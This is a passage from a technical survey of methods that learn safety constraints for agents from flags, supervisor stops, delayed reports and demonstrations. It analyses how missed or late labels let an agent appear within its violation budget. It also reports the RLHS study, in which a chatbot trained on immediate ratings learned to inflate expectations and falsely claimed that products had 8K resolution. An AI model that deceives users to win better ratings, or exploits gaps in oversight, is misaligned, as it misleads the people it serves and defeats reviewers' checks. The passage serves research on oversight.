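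$$N_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k,\qquad \rho_k=\frac{N_k}{N_{k-1}},\qquad N_0=1.$$

The cost of step $k$ is $-\log\rho_k$. If the probability is 0.98 after step 30 and 0.49 after step 31, then $\rho_{31}=0.5$ and step 31 has a cost of 0.69. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has zero cost, even if a violation has already occurred in the episode. The costs of an episode add up to $-\log N_T$.

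The network carries a summary of the earlier steps, so the same action can have different costs at different times. This matters when the rule tolerates some minor infractions. With a tolerance of 25, the first infraction may have a cost near zero and the one that crosses the limit a very high cost. RLSF instead gives an action in a given state one fixed cost. Low and colleagues describe their costs as a signal for controlling the agent and don't claim to recover the true cost of each step.

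They train the network on the likelihood of the labels, without RLSF's substitute loss. To keep the sums stable, they don't let any $\log\rho_k$ fall below −7. In the main experiments, they pretrained the network on existing data and labeled several points within each episode, which probably made it easier to train.

TraCeS doesn't need to know the tolerance. Developers instead choose the share of episodes that must be acceptable, which is $1-d$ if $d$ is the budget for violating episodes. (Low and colleagues write this acceptability rate itself as $d$, and set it to 0.9.) The requirement is that the average of $N_T$ over episodes is at least $1-d$. Constrained learning algorithms work with sums of costs, though, and $N_T$ is a product. Jensen's inequality, which implies that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, connects the two:

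$$\log\mathbb{E}[N_T]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\log N_T]=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}-\log\rho_k\Big].$$

The requirement on $N_T$ therefore also holds if the average total cost is at most $-\log(1-d)$, which is 0.0305 for a 3% budget.

This limit can be much stricter than the budget it replaces. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 1% of its episodes, and the network gives those episodes an $N_T$ of 0.01 and all others an $N_T$ of 1. The average $N_T$ is 0.99, above the required 0.97. But each violating episode costs 4.6, so the average cost is 0.046, which is over the limit. The agent would have to cut its violation rate to 0.66% to meet it. Low and colleagues bound the gap between the two sides of the inequality by the variance of $N_T$ divided by $2\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest value that $N_T$ can take. Even for a single step at the −7 limit, this multiplies the variance by about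 600,000, so the bound is of little practical use. They describe the bound as a worst-case diagnostic and point out that the looseness is on the cautious side.

Missed flags can eliminate this safety margin. At a recall of 40%, a network trained on the 200 confirmed flags learns that a violating episode has a 60% chance of going unflagged, so $N_T$ is 0.6 and the episode's cost is 0.51 instead of 4.6. The agent in the running example then appears to be within its budget, with an average cost of 0.026, when an accurate network would have given 0.23. Putting the 95 false alarms back raises the average to 0.035, slightly over the limit, but more than a quarter of that cost comes from acceptable episodes. TraCeS still assigns some cost to each violation, whereas RLSF's cutoff removes the cost altogether.

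### How well TraCeS finds violations

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which an episode was a violation if its total cost exceeded 25. Averaged over eight training runs, the TraCeS policies had a cost below 25 in all 12 tasks. Policies trained with a simpler network, which was trained to estimate the cost and the limit separately, exceeded 25 in seven. RLSF, which was given the limit, exceeded it in one of the eight tasks on which they could run it, and its costs were often much further below the limit than those of TraCeS. The costs TraCeS inferred tended to peak near the step when the true total crossed 25.

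TraCeS used labels from about 2,600 to 8,800 episodes, depending on the task. Each episode was labeled at checkpoints, which came every 5 steps in the four shorter tasks, so the labels were more informative than one label per episode. Since a violation can't be undone, a reviewer would need to mark only the first bad checkpoint, but that mark locates the violation to within a few steps.

A single label at the end of each episode can be enough, but not reliably. Low and colleagues also tested this on four tasks, with 5,000 labeled episodes each. The average cost stayed below 25 in two tasks and reached 26.6 in a third. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it was 50.8 with a standard deviation of 51.6, so results varied greatly between runs.

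The main results also don't show whether a policy met the acceptability rate developers chose, because they report average cost, while the constraint limits the share of violating episodes. A policy could average a cost of 20 and still exceed 25 in more than a tenth of its episodes.

### Random errors and missed violations

To test the effect of label errors, Low and colleagues reversed each checkpoint label with a fixed probability, using 1,000 labeled episodes per run. The table shows the resulting policies' average true cost, which should be at most 25.

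| Task | No errors | 5% reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

The TraCeS paper concludes that the method is robust to moderate noise, with costs near or below the limit in every task at error rates of up to 10%. This fairly describes three of the tasks, but not Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot. There, the average cost was 36% over the limit at a 5% error rate and almost twice the limit at 20%. Costs on Hopper also varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 20.6 at 5% errors and 55.2 at 20%), so the dip in average cost at 10% errors probably means little.

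Low and colleagues expect label noise to make the method more cautious, because it spreads out the values of $N_T$ and widens the gap in Jensen's inequality. The AntRun and CarRun results fit this explanation at moderate error rates, where costs and rewards were both lower. But at 20% error, both tasks earned much less reward than with clean labels and still went slightly over the limit.

These errors are also easier to correct than those human reviewers are likely to make. Suppose a violation occurs at step 30 of a 1,000-step episode. With checkpoints every 20 steps, 49 labels should record it. If each label is reversed independently with 20% probability, about 39 are still right, and the network can learn from the majority. A reviewer who misses the violation will probably get all 49 wrong. Random reversals also create false alarms, which offset some of the missed violations. When reviewers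 miss many violations and raise few false alarms, most of the errors lower the learned cost, so the test gives little reason to expect robustness to such errors.

In their small human study, Low and colleagues counted a fall by HalfCheetah as the violation and turned off the reward so that only the labels guided learning. They ran each method three times, with 100 labeled episodes per run. A person who didn't know which method had produced each episode then judged the trained policies. On average, 66.7% of TraCeS's episodes were free of falls, compared with 50.0% for RLSF and 33.3% for the simpler network. The standard deviations across runs were 17.0, 8.2 and 26.2 percentage points, so three runs are too few to establish the ranking firmly. Because falls are obvious, the study tests learning from few labels more than learning from unreliable ones.

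TraCeS also assumes that violations are permanent. Low and colleagues intend it for events such as crashing or entering a forbidden region. If an agent corrects a mistake, for instance by cancelling a wrong payment before it goes through, and the reviewer then accepts the episode, $N_t$ should rise again, but TraCeS does not allow this.

### Comparing flagged episodes with an unlabeled pile

RLSF and TraCeS both treat an unflagged episode as acceptable. SafeMIL treats it as unlabeled, as PU learning does. It draws one group of $K$ flagged episodes and another group of $K$ unlabeled ones, adds up the learned step costs in each, and trains the network to give the flagged group the higher average. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled episodes is acceptable, the unlabeled group contains at least one acceptable episode with probability

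$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

For the 9,800 unlabeled episodes in the running example, $\alpha$ is about 97%, so even a group of one is acceptable about that often. Larger groups matter more when violations are common. They also help when the method samples short pieces of episodes, because a piece of a flagged episode may contain nothing harmful.

Burnwal and colleagues assume that violating episodes have similar total costs, so it again matters that the flagged ones are typical. The comparison depends only on the difference between the two groups' average costs. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to every step's cost leaves that difference unchanged. The learned cost can therefore rank episodes, but it doesn't give a total that developers could check against a 3% budget. SafeMIL uses this ranking to give less weight to high-cost episodes when it trains a policy to imitate the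 unlabeled data.

### Learning the policy without a cost function

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, do not estimate step costs. They argue that learning reward and cost models before training the policy works for language models, where each answer can count as a single decision, but that errors in the reward and cost models accumulate over a long control task. The constrained learning that follows can add more errors. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on recorded segments, using people's judgments of which of two segments did the task better and, separately, whether each segment was safe.

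PreSa scores a segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the policy is to take its actions than a reference policy trained to imitate the data:

$$u(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^t\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-z,$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant and $z$ is the average score over segments. A sigmoid function turns $u(\sigma)$ into a probability that the segment is acceptable. Training then fits the task preferences, subject to the condition that the average probability given to the correct safety label is at least $\delta$. To meet this condition, the policy has to make the actions in acceptable segments more likely and those in flagged segments less likely. As with RLSF's copied labels, a flag initially counts against every action in the segment, and harmless actions recover only because they also appear in acceptable segments.

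Developers also can't calculate which value of $\delta$ would meet a budget such as a 3% violation rate, because the condition only limits how badly the policy classifies recorded segments. They would have to find the value by trial and error, which was one of the objections to fixed penalties. In a task with a circling drone, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where the limit is 1, but at 0.85 the cost was still 1.13.

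Gong and colleagues compared PreSa with a version of Safe RLHF that learns a reward and a cost first. With labels simulated from the true costs, PreSa was safer but usually earned less reward. On the simulated driving tasks they report, PreSa had an average cost of 0.44 and a reward of 0.27, while the alternative had 1.28 and 0.39. PreSa still exceeded the cost limit on some robot tasks. They also collected human labels for two driving tasks and had people judge the results without knowing which method they were watching. PreSa drove safely in 87% of episodes at an intersection and 83% in a U-turn task, compared with 70% and 55% for the alternative. The same people had also given preferences that mixed safety with task performance, and a policy trained on those drove safely in 80% and 73% of episodes.

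PreSa's weighting of the two kinds of label may help with missed flags. If flagged and unflagged segments have equal total weight, each of the 295 flagged episodes in the running example counts about 33 times as much as an unflagged one. At the start of training, the 200 flagged unchecked payments then outweigh the 300 missed ones, and the safety part of the loss makes unchecked payments less likely. Without the weighting, the missed ones would outweigh the flagged ones, and training would encourage unchecked payments. Even with the weighting, training would at first encourage any kind of violation that reviewers flag less than 2.95% of the time, the average flag rate over all episodes.

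## Stop signals and reports that arrive late

The methods in the previous section assume that developers have every label before training starts, but some labels come late. A supervisor's reaction delay, usually seconds long, can attach the label to the wrong step. A reporting delay, such as the weeks before a customer finds a wrong payment on a bank statement, makes recent episodes look safer than they are.

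### When a supervisor stops the agent

Baur and colleagues model a supervisor who grows more likely to intervene as mistakes pile up. Their method, MAVRL, learns a reward rather than a cost, so it measures a mistake by the reward it gives up. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can still expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, the suboptimality of step $t$ is

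$$\Delta_t=\max_b Q(s_t,b)-Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The probability of a stop at step $t$, provided that none has happened yet, is called the hazard:

$$h_t=1-\exp\Big(-\kappa\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{\,t-k}\Delta_k\Big).$$

Here $\kappa$ sets how readily the supervisor stops the agent, and $\rho$, which is at most 1, sets how much an earlier mistake still counts. The probability that the supervisor stops the agent at step $t$ is the hazard at that step times the probability of no earlier stop, $h_t\prod_{k<t}(1-h_k)$.

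Suppose an agent wastes a little time at step 1, submits a payment without checking the account number at step 2, and logs out correctly at step 3. With $\kappa=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the model gives:

| Step | Suboptimality | Discounted total | Hazard | Probability that the stop comes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wastes time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18% | 18% |
| 2. Unchecked payment | 1.0 | 1.1 | 67% | 55% |
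| 3. Logs out | 0 | 0.55 | 42% | 12% |

A method that assigned the cost to the step where the stop came would sometimes penalize logging out. In MAVRL's model, a stop at step 3 is mainly evidence against the payment, which contributes 0.5 of the 0.55 at that step.

In the remaining 16% of cases, the supervisor doesn't stop the agent. The segment is then censored, as the first section explained, and its likelihood is the product of the three probabilities of not stopping. The lack of a stop is therefore evidence that the behaviour was acceptable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how readily the supervisor is assumed to intervene. If the real supervisor were 20 times less ready to intervene ($\kappa=0.05$), the same bad segment would go unstopped 91% of the time, and a learner that still assumed $\kappa=1$ would treat the lack of a stop as much stronger evidence than it is.

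Baur and colleagues tested an error of this size in simple grid worlds. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 a nearly optimal one, policies trained on stops alone scored 84.1 in one grid and 90.0 in another when the model had the right sensitivity. When the simulated supervisor was 20 times less ready to stop than the model assumed, the scores fell to 29.0 and 20.0. Adding demonstrations, comparisons and ratings raised them to 100 and 90. But the simulated stops came from the same hazard formula that the model used, so the tests don't show whether the formula describes people.

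One reason for doubt is that the model has no reaction time. The hazard jumps at the step of the mistake and then fades, while a person needs time to understand what they saw. Baur and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.1 in their simulations, so a mistake counts a tenth as much one step later and a thousandth as much after three. If a real supervisor took three steps to react, the model would attribute the stop to the wrong step. The suboptimality also includes wasted time, so a stop made out of impatience looks the same as one made because of harm. Developers who want a cost function could replace $\Delta_t$ with an estimated step cost, though Baur and colleagues don't test this.

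Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, model a stop as a choice between two complete episodes. In one, the agent stays where the supervisor halted it, and in the other it carries on. The supervisor is more likely to choose the halt when it leads to more reward. This suits a supervisor who steps in before harm occurs, but the learner has to know how the episode would have continued, which nobody observes after a real stop. Larian and colleagues found that five stops ruled out fewer reward functions than five demonstrations, five comparisons or five corrections did. In Baur and colleagues' tests, however, stops strongly constrained the unsafe regions, which matter most for learning a cost function.

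Earlier work on live feedback did allow for reaction time. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated an observer who told an agent in a maze whether each move had brought it closer to the goal. The feedback came zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, and the observer sometimes gave none. An agent that simply added the feedback to its reward learned faster than one that had no feedback, but only when the feedback was immediate.

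DQN-TAMER instead applies each piece of feedback to several recent steps and learns to predict feedback separately from the reward. It wrongly treated the three delays as equally likely but still learned faster than the alternatives, so a rough estimate of the delay may be enough. If a stop at step 32 could refer to any of steps 30 to 32, all three get some blame at first, but over many episodes only the harmful step is blamed consistently.

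Two things limit what this shows about constraints. The observers were simulated, except in a demonstration where a robot car read a person's facial expressions and misread about 15% of them. DQN-TAMER also reduces the weight of human feedback towards zero during training, because the maze has its own reward for reaching the goal. The weight on a constraint can't fade like this, since the task reward gives the agent no reason to keep to the rule.

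### Turning a stop into step costs

Gelo and colleagues' method, Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), starts from recorded episodes and doesn't model the supervisor. Each episode is labeled 1 if someone stopped it and 0 otherwise, and stopped episodes end at the stop. RCI uses only these existing labels, while TraCeS and RLSF collect new ones during training.

A sequence model, which reads the episode step by step, learns to predict the label. Let $\hat C_t$ be its prediction after step $t$, and $C$ the actual label. The cost of each step is the change in the prediction, and the last step $T$ also gets whatever the model failed to predict:

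$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \tilde c_T=\hat C_T-\hat C_{T-1}+\big(C-\hat C_T\big).$$

The prediction is set to zero before the first step. Suppose it is 0.05 after the first step and stays there until the unchecked payment, when it jumps to 0.75. It then rises gradually to 0.80 by the time the supervisor stops the agent. The payment gets a cost of 0.70, the other changes add 0.10, and the final correction adds 0.20, for a total of 1, which equals the label. The intermediate predictions cancel in this sum, so the costs add up to the label however inaccurate the model's predictions are.

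Gelo and colleagues prove that, because the totals match, the same policies stay within the budget as before and the same one is best. The Lagrangian is also unchanged for every penalty weight. RCI's advantage therefore has to come from easier learning. With the original labels, the network that predicts future cost sees a nonzero value only at the stop, while redistributed costs give it something to learn from at earlier steps. (The proof adds up costs without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost from step 60 to step 30 makes it count about 35% more.)

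The theorem preserves the label, including any error in it. If the supervisor misses the payment in the example, the label is 0 and the final correction is −0.80. The payment still gets a constraint cost of 0.70, but the last step gets a negative cost that brings the total to zero.

The same thing happens across the running example. At a recall of 40%, a well-trained sequence model predicts about 0.4 after an unchecked payment. The final correction adds 0.6 in each of the 200 flagged violations and subtracts 0.4 in each of the 300 missed ones. These corrections cancel, leaving the violations with a total cost of 200 instead of 500. Including the 95 false alarms, the average cost is 2.95% per episode, which equals the flag rate, so the agent still appears to meet its 3% budget.

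Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. For each task they recorded 5,000 episodes, many of them unsafe. An automated evaluator, rather than a person, marked the first step at which the car came within a set distance of another vehicle or the arm entered the zone, and cut the episode there. The labels therefore had no reaction delay and no missed violations.

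Gelo and colleagues report that RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks. In driving, the loss of reward compared with a policy that ignored safety was not statistically significant ($p=0.35$), but with only a few training runs, a real loss could easily go undetected. One comparison method used the stop labels as they were, and the other trained a classifier to recognise dangerous steps. For every method, they tried several budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so the results show each method at its safest. With a strict budget, the car kept large distances and left the highway.

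The learned costs rose gradually as the car approached traffic, whereas the original labels put almost all the cost at the final unsafe position. But Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds steps that predict a violation, which may not be the steps that cause it. In the previous section's example, the agent often skips the invoice page before an unchecked payment, so skipping the page would raise the prediction of a violation and receive part of the cost.

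In the first section's tests with shifted stops and with 20% of labels reversed, violations rose less with RCI than with the two alternatives. Neither test closely resembles a tired or slow supervisor. The shifts go in both directions and average out near the true step, whereas a slow supervisor always stops late. When violations are rare, random reversals mostly create false alarms. In the running example, they would hide 100 violations and flag 1,900 acceptable episodes, raising the flag rate to 23%, so the agent would become more cautious.

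### Reports that arrive after the episode

Online advertisers have studied reporting delay because a person who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product much later. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, mentions delays of up to a month. If the advertiser records every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure, recent advertisements look worse than they are. Similarly, a recent policy looks better than it is if actions with no violation report yet are recorded as safe.

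Suppose the flags in the running example come from customers instead of reviewers, and 295 of the 10,000 episodes will eventually be reported. An episode can be silent because nobody will ever report it or because the report is still on its way. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that someone eventually reports episode $x$, and assume that the delay before a report follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$ days. The share of eventual reports that arrive within $u$ days is then

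$$F(u)=1-\exp(-u/m).$$

With a mean delay of 10 days, only 39% of the eventual reports on five-day-old episodes have arrived, or about 116 of the 295. Dividing the number received by 0.39 gives the eventual total.

Individual cases need a little more. An episode reported after $D$ days contributes $q(x)\,\frac{1}{m}\exp(-D/m)$ to the likelihood, the chance of an eventual report multiplied by the density of that delay. An episode that is still silent after $u$ days contributes the probability of silence,

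$$1-q(x)+q(x)\exp(-u/m).$$

The first part, $1-q(x)$, covers episodes that nobody will report, and the rest covers reports that are late. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report is still to come is

$$\frac{q(x)\exp(-u/m)}{1-q(x)+q(x)\exp(-u/m)}.$$

If customers eventually report a clear violation 40% of the time, the probability that a report is still to come is 29% after five days of silence and 3% after 30. Developers can alternate between computing these probabilities and refitting the model, as in the expectation-maximisation algorithm of the earlier sections. In Chapelle's model, the average delay can also depend on the case. Developers fit the model of the delay together with the model of whether a report will come, but keep only the second.

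The result is an eventual report rate, which still leaves out violations that nobody ever reports. To estimate the violation rate, developers also have to apply the correction for recall and false alarms, and they must correct for the delay first. If reports of real violations and false alarms arrive equally fast, the combined formula is

$$p=\frac{\tilde q/F(u)-f}{r-f},$$

where $\tilde q$ is the report rate so far. With 116 reports after five days, this gives the true 5%. An operator who forgot to divide by $F(u)$ would get 0.4%, because the false-alarm rate of 1% describes the complete set of reports, and subtracting all of it from the incomplete set removes nearly everything.

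A change of policy makes the problem worse. Suppose the developers replace the agent with one that breaks the rule in 10% of episodes, twice as often as before. Customers will eventually report 4.9% of its episodes, but after five days they have reported only 1.9%. Reports on the old agent are now complete, at 2.95% of its episodes. The new agent therefore appears about a third safer than the old one, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ falls when it should rise.

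### Getting the delay right

Developers can easily underestimate the average delay. If they average the delays of the reports received within five days, they get about 2.3 days, because the average leaves out every report that takes longer. They would then conclude that 89% of reports had already arrived. The likelihood above avoids this mistake by also counting episodes without reports, but it is safer to estimate the delay from old episodes whose reports have all arrived.

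The shape of the delay distribution matters as well as its mean. *Display advertising* (2017) describes delays between a click and a purchase that range from milliseconds to months, which a single exponential curve may fit badly. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) estimates the curve's shape from the data and reports better predictions on a real dataset than a method that assumes an exponential curve. However, *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) reports that the delay before a click on a Twitter advertisement looked exponential. Delays in complaints could easily have a different shape. If every customer noticed wrong payments at a check on day 10, the average delay would still be 10 days, but no reports would arrive by day 5, so no correction could produce an estimate at that point.

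Reporting delays may also vary by type of violation. Suppose 175 of the 200 correct reports in the running example concern blatant violations and take two days on average, while the other 25 concern subtle ones and take 66 days. The overall average is still 10 days, but after five days about 161 of the blatant reports and only two of the subtle ones have arrived. Dividing these counts by 0.39 gives an estimate of more than twice the true number of blatant reports but only about five of the 25 subtle ones. A cost function trained on these reports would assign almost no cost to subtle violations.

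This is the propensity problem from PU learning, except that the propensity grows as an episode ages. If developers know how the delay depends on the type of case, they can weight each report by the inverse of its propensity, as before. *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions* (2019) uses inverse propensity scores for delayed purchases, partly because its authors consider the exponential assumption too strict for much real data. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, also reweight the training data and prove that their estimate converges to the right answer as the data grow. But for subtle violations after five days, the weight would be about 14, so the estimate would depend on a couple of reports.

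### Waiting or acting early

Developers can avoid most of these assumptions by waiting. The table shows the same 10,000 episodes at increasing ages, with a mean delay of 10 days. Both estimates correct for recall and false alarms, and the intervals assume that developers know the delay distribution and error rates.

| Age of episodes | Reports that have arrived | Estimate ignoring delay | Estimate correcting for delay (95% interval) |
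|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 39% | 0.4% | 5.0% (3.6% to 6.4%) |
| 10 days | 63% | 2.2% | 5.0% (3.9% to 6.1%) |
| 20 days | 86% | 4.0% | 5.0% (4.1% to 5.9%) |
| 30 days | 95% | 4.6% | 5.0% (4.1% to 5.9%) |

If the delay distribution is known, waiting five days is enough to show that the agent is over its 3% budget, and waiting another 25 makes the estimate only moderately more precise. Waiting is much more valuable if the distribution isn't known. Developers who believed that the average delay was five days would estimate a violation rate of 2.1% after five days, which is under budget, but 4.6% after 30 days.

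Violations accumulate while an agent waits for late reports. An agent that completes 1,000 episodes a day and breaks the rule in 5% of them commits 1,500 violations in 30 days. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) describes a similar trade-off in advertising, between accurate labels and an up-to-date model. Ktena and colleagues found that delaying updates by even five minutes could seriously damage predictions, because users and campaigns change quickly.

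Their solution is to train on each advertisement immediately as if nobody will click on it, and to add a second copy with a positive label if someone does. This makes clicks look rarer than they are, but by a known amount. In terms of reports, an episode with an eventual report probability of $q$ appears once without a report and, on average, $q$ times with one, so the model learns

$$b=\frac{q}{1+q},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

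An episode that customers report 40% of the time gets a score of 0.29, which the formula converts back to 0.4. The formula needs no delay distribution, but it is exact only after the late reports have arrived. Ktena and colleagues also tried reweighting the examples and a positive-unlabeled (PU) loss. With a deep network and 668 million of Twitter's own records, all three methods did better than Chapelle's loss, which had been best with a linear model on a smaller public dataset. In live tests, revenue per thousand requests was 55% higher than with ordinary training.

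Developers of an agent with 10,000 episodes can keep the whole record, so they don't need second copies. They can store the date of each episode and change its label from 0 to 1 when a report arrives. They then have to retrain the cost function and recompute the agent's average cost, because correcting the record doesn't undo training on the old labels. If the policy has since changed, developers can still use a late report to train the cost function to recognize harmful actions, but the violation counts toward the violation rate of the policy that ran the episode.

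A system can also choose between policies before all the reports arrive. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) does this for advertising with Thompson sampling, which tries each option roughly in proportion to its probability of being the best. The method estimates eventual purchases from incomplete data during the experiment. For an agent, a similar scheme could move work away from a policy that looks likely to exceed its budget without waiting a month for proof. It would have to estimate the reports still to come, or it would favour whichever policy was newest.

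### Judgments made after the consequences are known

All these corrections treat an early label as an incomplete version of a later one, but a person may also judge an episode differently once they know its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 people using a shopping chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then found out whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

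One version of the chatbot had learned from feedback given right after a conversation, and another from feedback given after the outcome was known.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical even though one chatbot was much worse. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served the participant. In an example from the simulations, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did.

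Liang and colleagues explain that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction, so training rewards it for raising expectations. In their simulations, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the actual benefit to users fell. This is worse than a fixed recall of 40%, because an agent that learns to sound reassuring lowers the reviewers' recall as it trains. Correcting for delay can't help either, because the misleading label arrives on time.

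Real consequences can take too long to arrive, and exposing people to harm to collect labels may be unethical, so RLHS simulates the consequences. A language model plays the user and makes a decision, and the evaluator sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback. The simulation can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone. A language model also replaced the human evaluator during training, so the study with people tested the finished chatbots but not whether human hindsight feedback would train them equally well. The outcomes were simple to check, and Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

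Knowing how an action turned out helps people apply some rules more than others. If the rule is that customers must not lose money, people who know where a payment went can apply it well. But if the rule is that the agent must check every account number, an unchecked payment that happens to reach the right account is still a violation, and the customer will have no reason to complain. Reports based on consequences would miss most violations of such a rule, however long the developers waited.

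## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Unlike flags, stops and complaints, demonstrations don't label the agent's behavior, so the learner has to infer the rule from what an expert avoids. Suppose that in the running example an experienced clerk checks the account number before every payment, although skipping the check would save time. If the reward measures only speed, the clerk is giving up reward, and the most likely explanation is that a rule forbids unchecked payments. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints this way from a known reward and a set of demonstrations. No reviewer has to notice a violation, so ICRL can in principle find rules that reviewers rarely enforce.

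### A three-by-three grid

A robot starts in the bottom left of this grid and has to reach the bottom right. It can move up, down, left or right, and each step costs 1.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| Start | X | Goal |

The direct route through X takes two steps, but an expert takes the four-step route through D, E and F. Either the expert chose badly or the rule forbids X. Judging which is more likely requires a model of how often experts choose badly.

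Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a model in which better routes are exponentially more likely. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of route $\tau$ and $K$ is the set of forbidden cells, then

$$P(\tau\mid K)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(K)}\ \text{ if }\tau\text{ avoids }K,\ \text{ and }0\text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(K)=\sum_{\tau\text{ avoiding }K}e^{R(\tau)}.$$

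Nine routes reach the goal in at most six steps without visiting a cell twice. One takes two steps, three take four and five take six. With nothing forbidden, an expert would take the direct route 67% of the time and the demonstrated route 9% of the time. With X forbidden, only four routes remain, and the expert would take the demonstrated one 71% of the time. The demonstration is therefore about eight times as likely if the rule forbids X.

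For $N$ independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid K)=\frac{1}{Z(K)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\tau_i)},$$

provided that none of them enters $K$. The rewards don't depend on $K$, so the best constraint is the one that makes $Z(K)$ as small as possible without excluding a demonstration. It rules out the routes that an unconstrained expert would most probably have taken.

Trying every combination of cells takes too long in a large grid, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time. In each round it forbids a cell, action or feature that no demonstration uses, choosing the one that an expert would most probably have used under the constraints found so far. In the grid, 87% of the probability passes through X, 6% through B, and less than 4% through A or C, so the algorithm forbids X. This greedy method isn't always optimal, but after two rounds its choices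 cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would cover. The guarantee falls with more rounds, but never below 63%.

The algorithm stops when another constraint would bring its predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations, as measured by KL divergence. In the grid, forbidding X reduces the divergence by 2.06, and forbidding B as well reduces it by another 0.34. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their tests, the algorithm would forbid both cells, although an expert has little reason to enter B anyway. More demonstrations usually prevent this mistake. If the rule forbids only X, an expert who behaves like the model takes a six-step route 29% of the time, and all six-step routes go through B. At least one of ten demonstrations would then enter B with 97% probability. But an expert who always takes the shortest permitted route would never enter B,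 however many demonstrations we collected.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the algorithm had to find it, using a reward estimated from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

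Malik and colleagues extended the likelihood to continuous states and actions in 2021. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. A network $\phi_\theta(s,a)$ gives the probability that an action is acceptable in a state, and the cost is $1-\phi_\theta(s,a)$. The product of $\phi_\theta$ over an episode replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a route avoids the forbidden cells. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

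$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\big)\;-\;N\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\phi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy under the current constraint. The left term makes the experts' actions more acceptable, and the right term makes the policy's own actions less acceptable. Training alternates between updating the constraint and updating the policy. In the grid, the policy first goes through X. No expert does, so the cost of X rises until the policy goes around it. Once the policy behaves like the experts, the two terms cancel. A further penalty on the size of the constraint discourages the network from forbidding more than it needs to.

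Multiplying over steps makes the judgment strict, as in RLSF's original likelihood. Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that one unfamiliar step can cause a whole episode to be rejected, which makes the agent too conservative. They also warn of the opposite error, where the agent can still favor an episode with enough reward when the network is undecided about some of its steps.

### Demonstrations as the confirmed class

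When the policy and the experts visit the same acceptable state, the two gradient terms oppose each other, and the network may mark that state as forbidden. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) avoids this with a form of positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. Its method, PUCL, reverses the classes used for flags, so the labeled examples are acceptable states from demonstrations rather than confirmed violations. The unlabeled states come from runs in which the agent earned more reward than the expert. Such a run probably broke the rule somewhere, but many of its states may be acceptable.

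Each round of PUCL has four steps:

1. Train a policy under the current constraint and run it from the experts' starting points.
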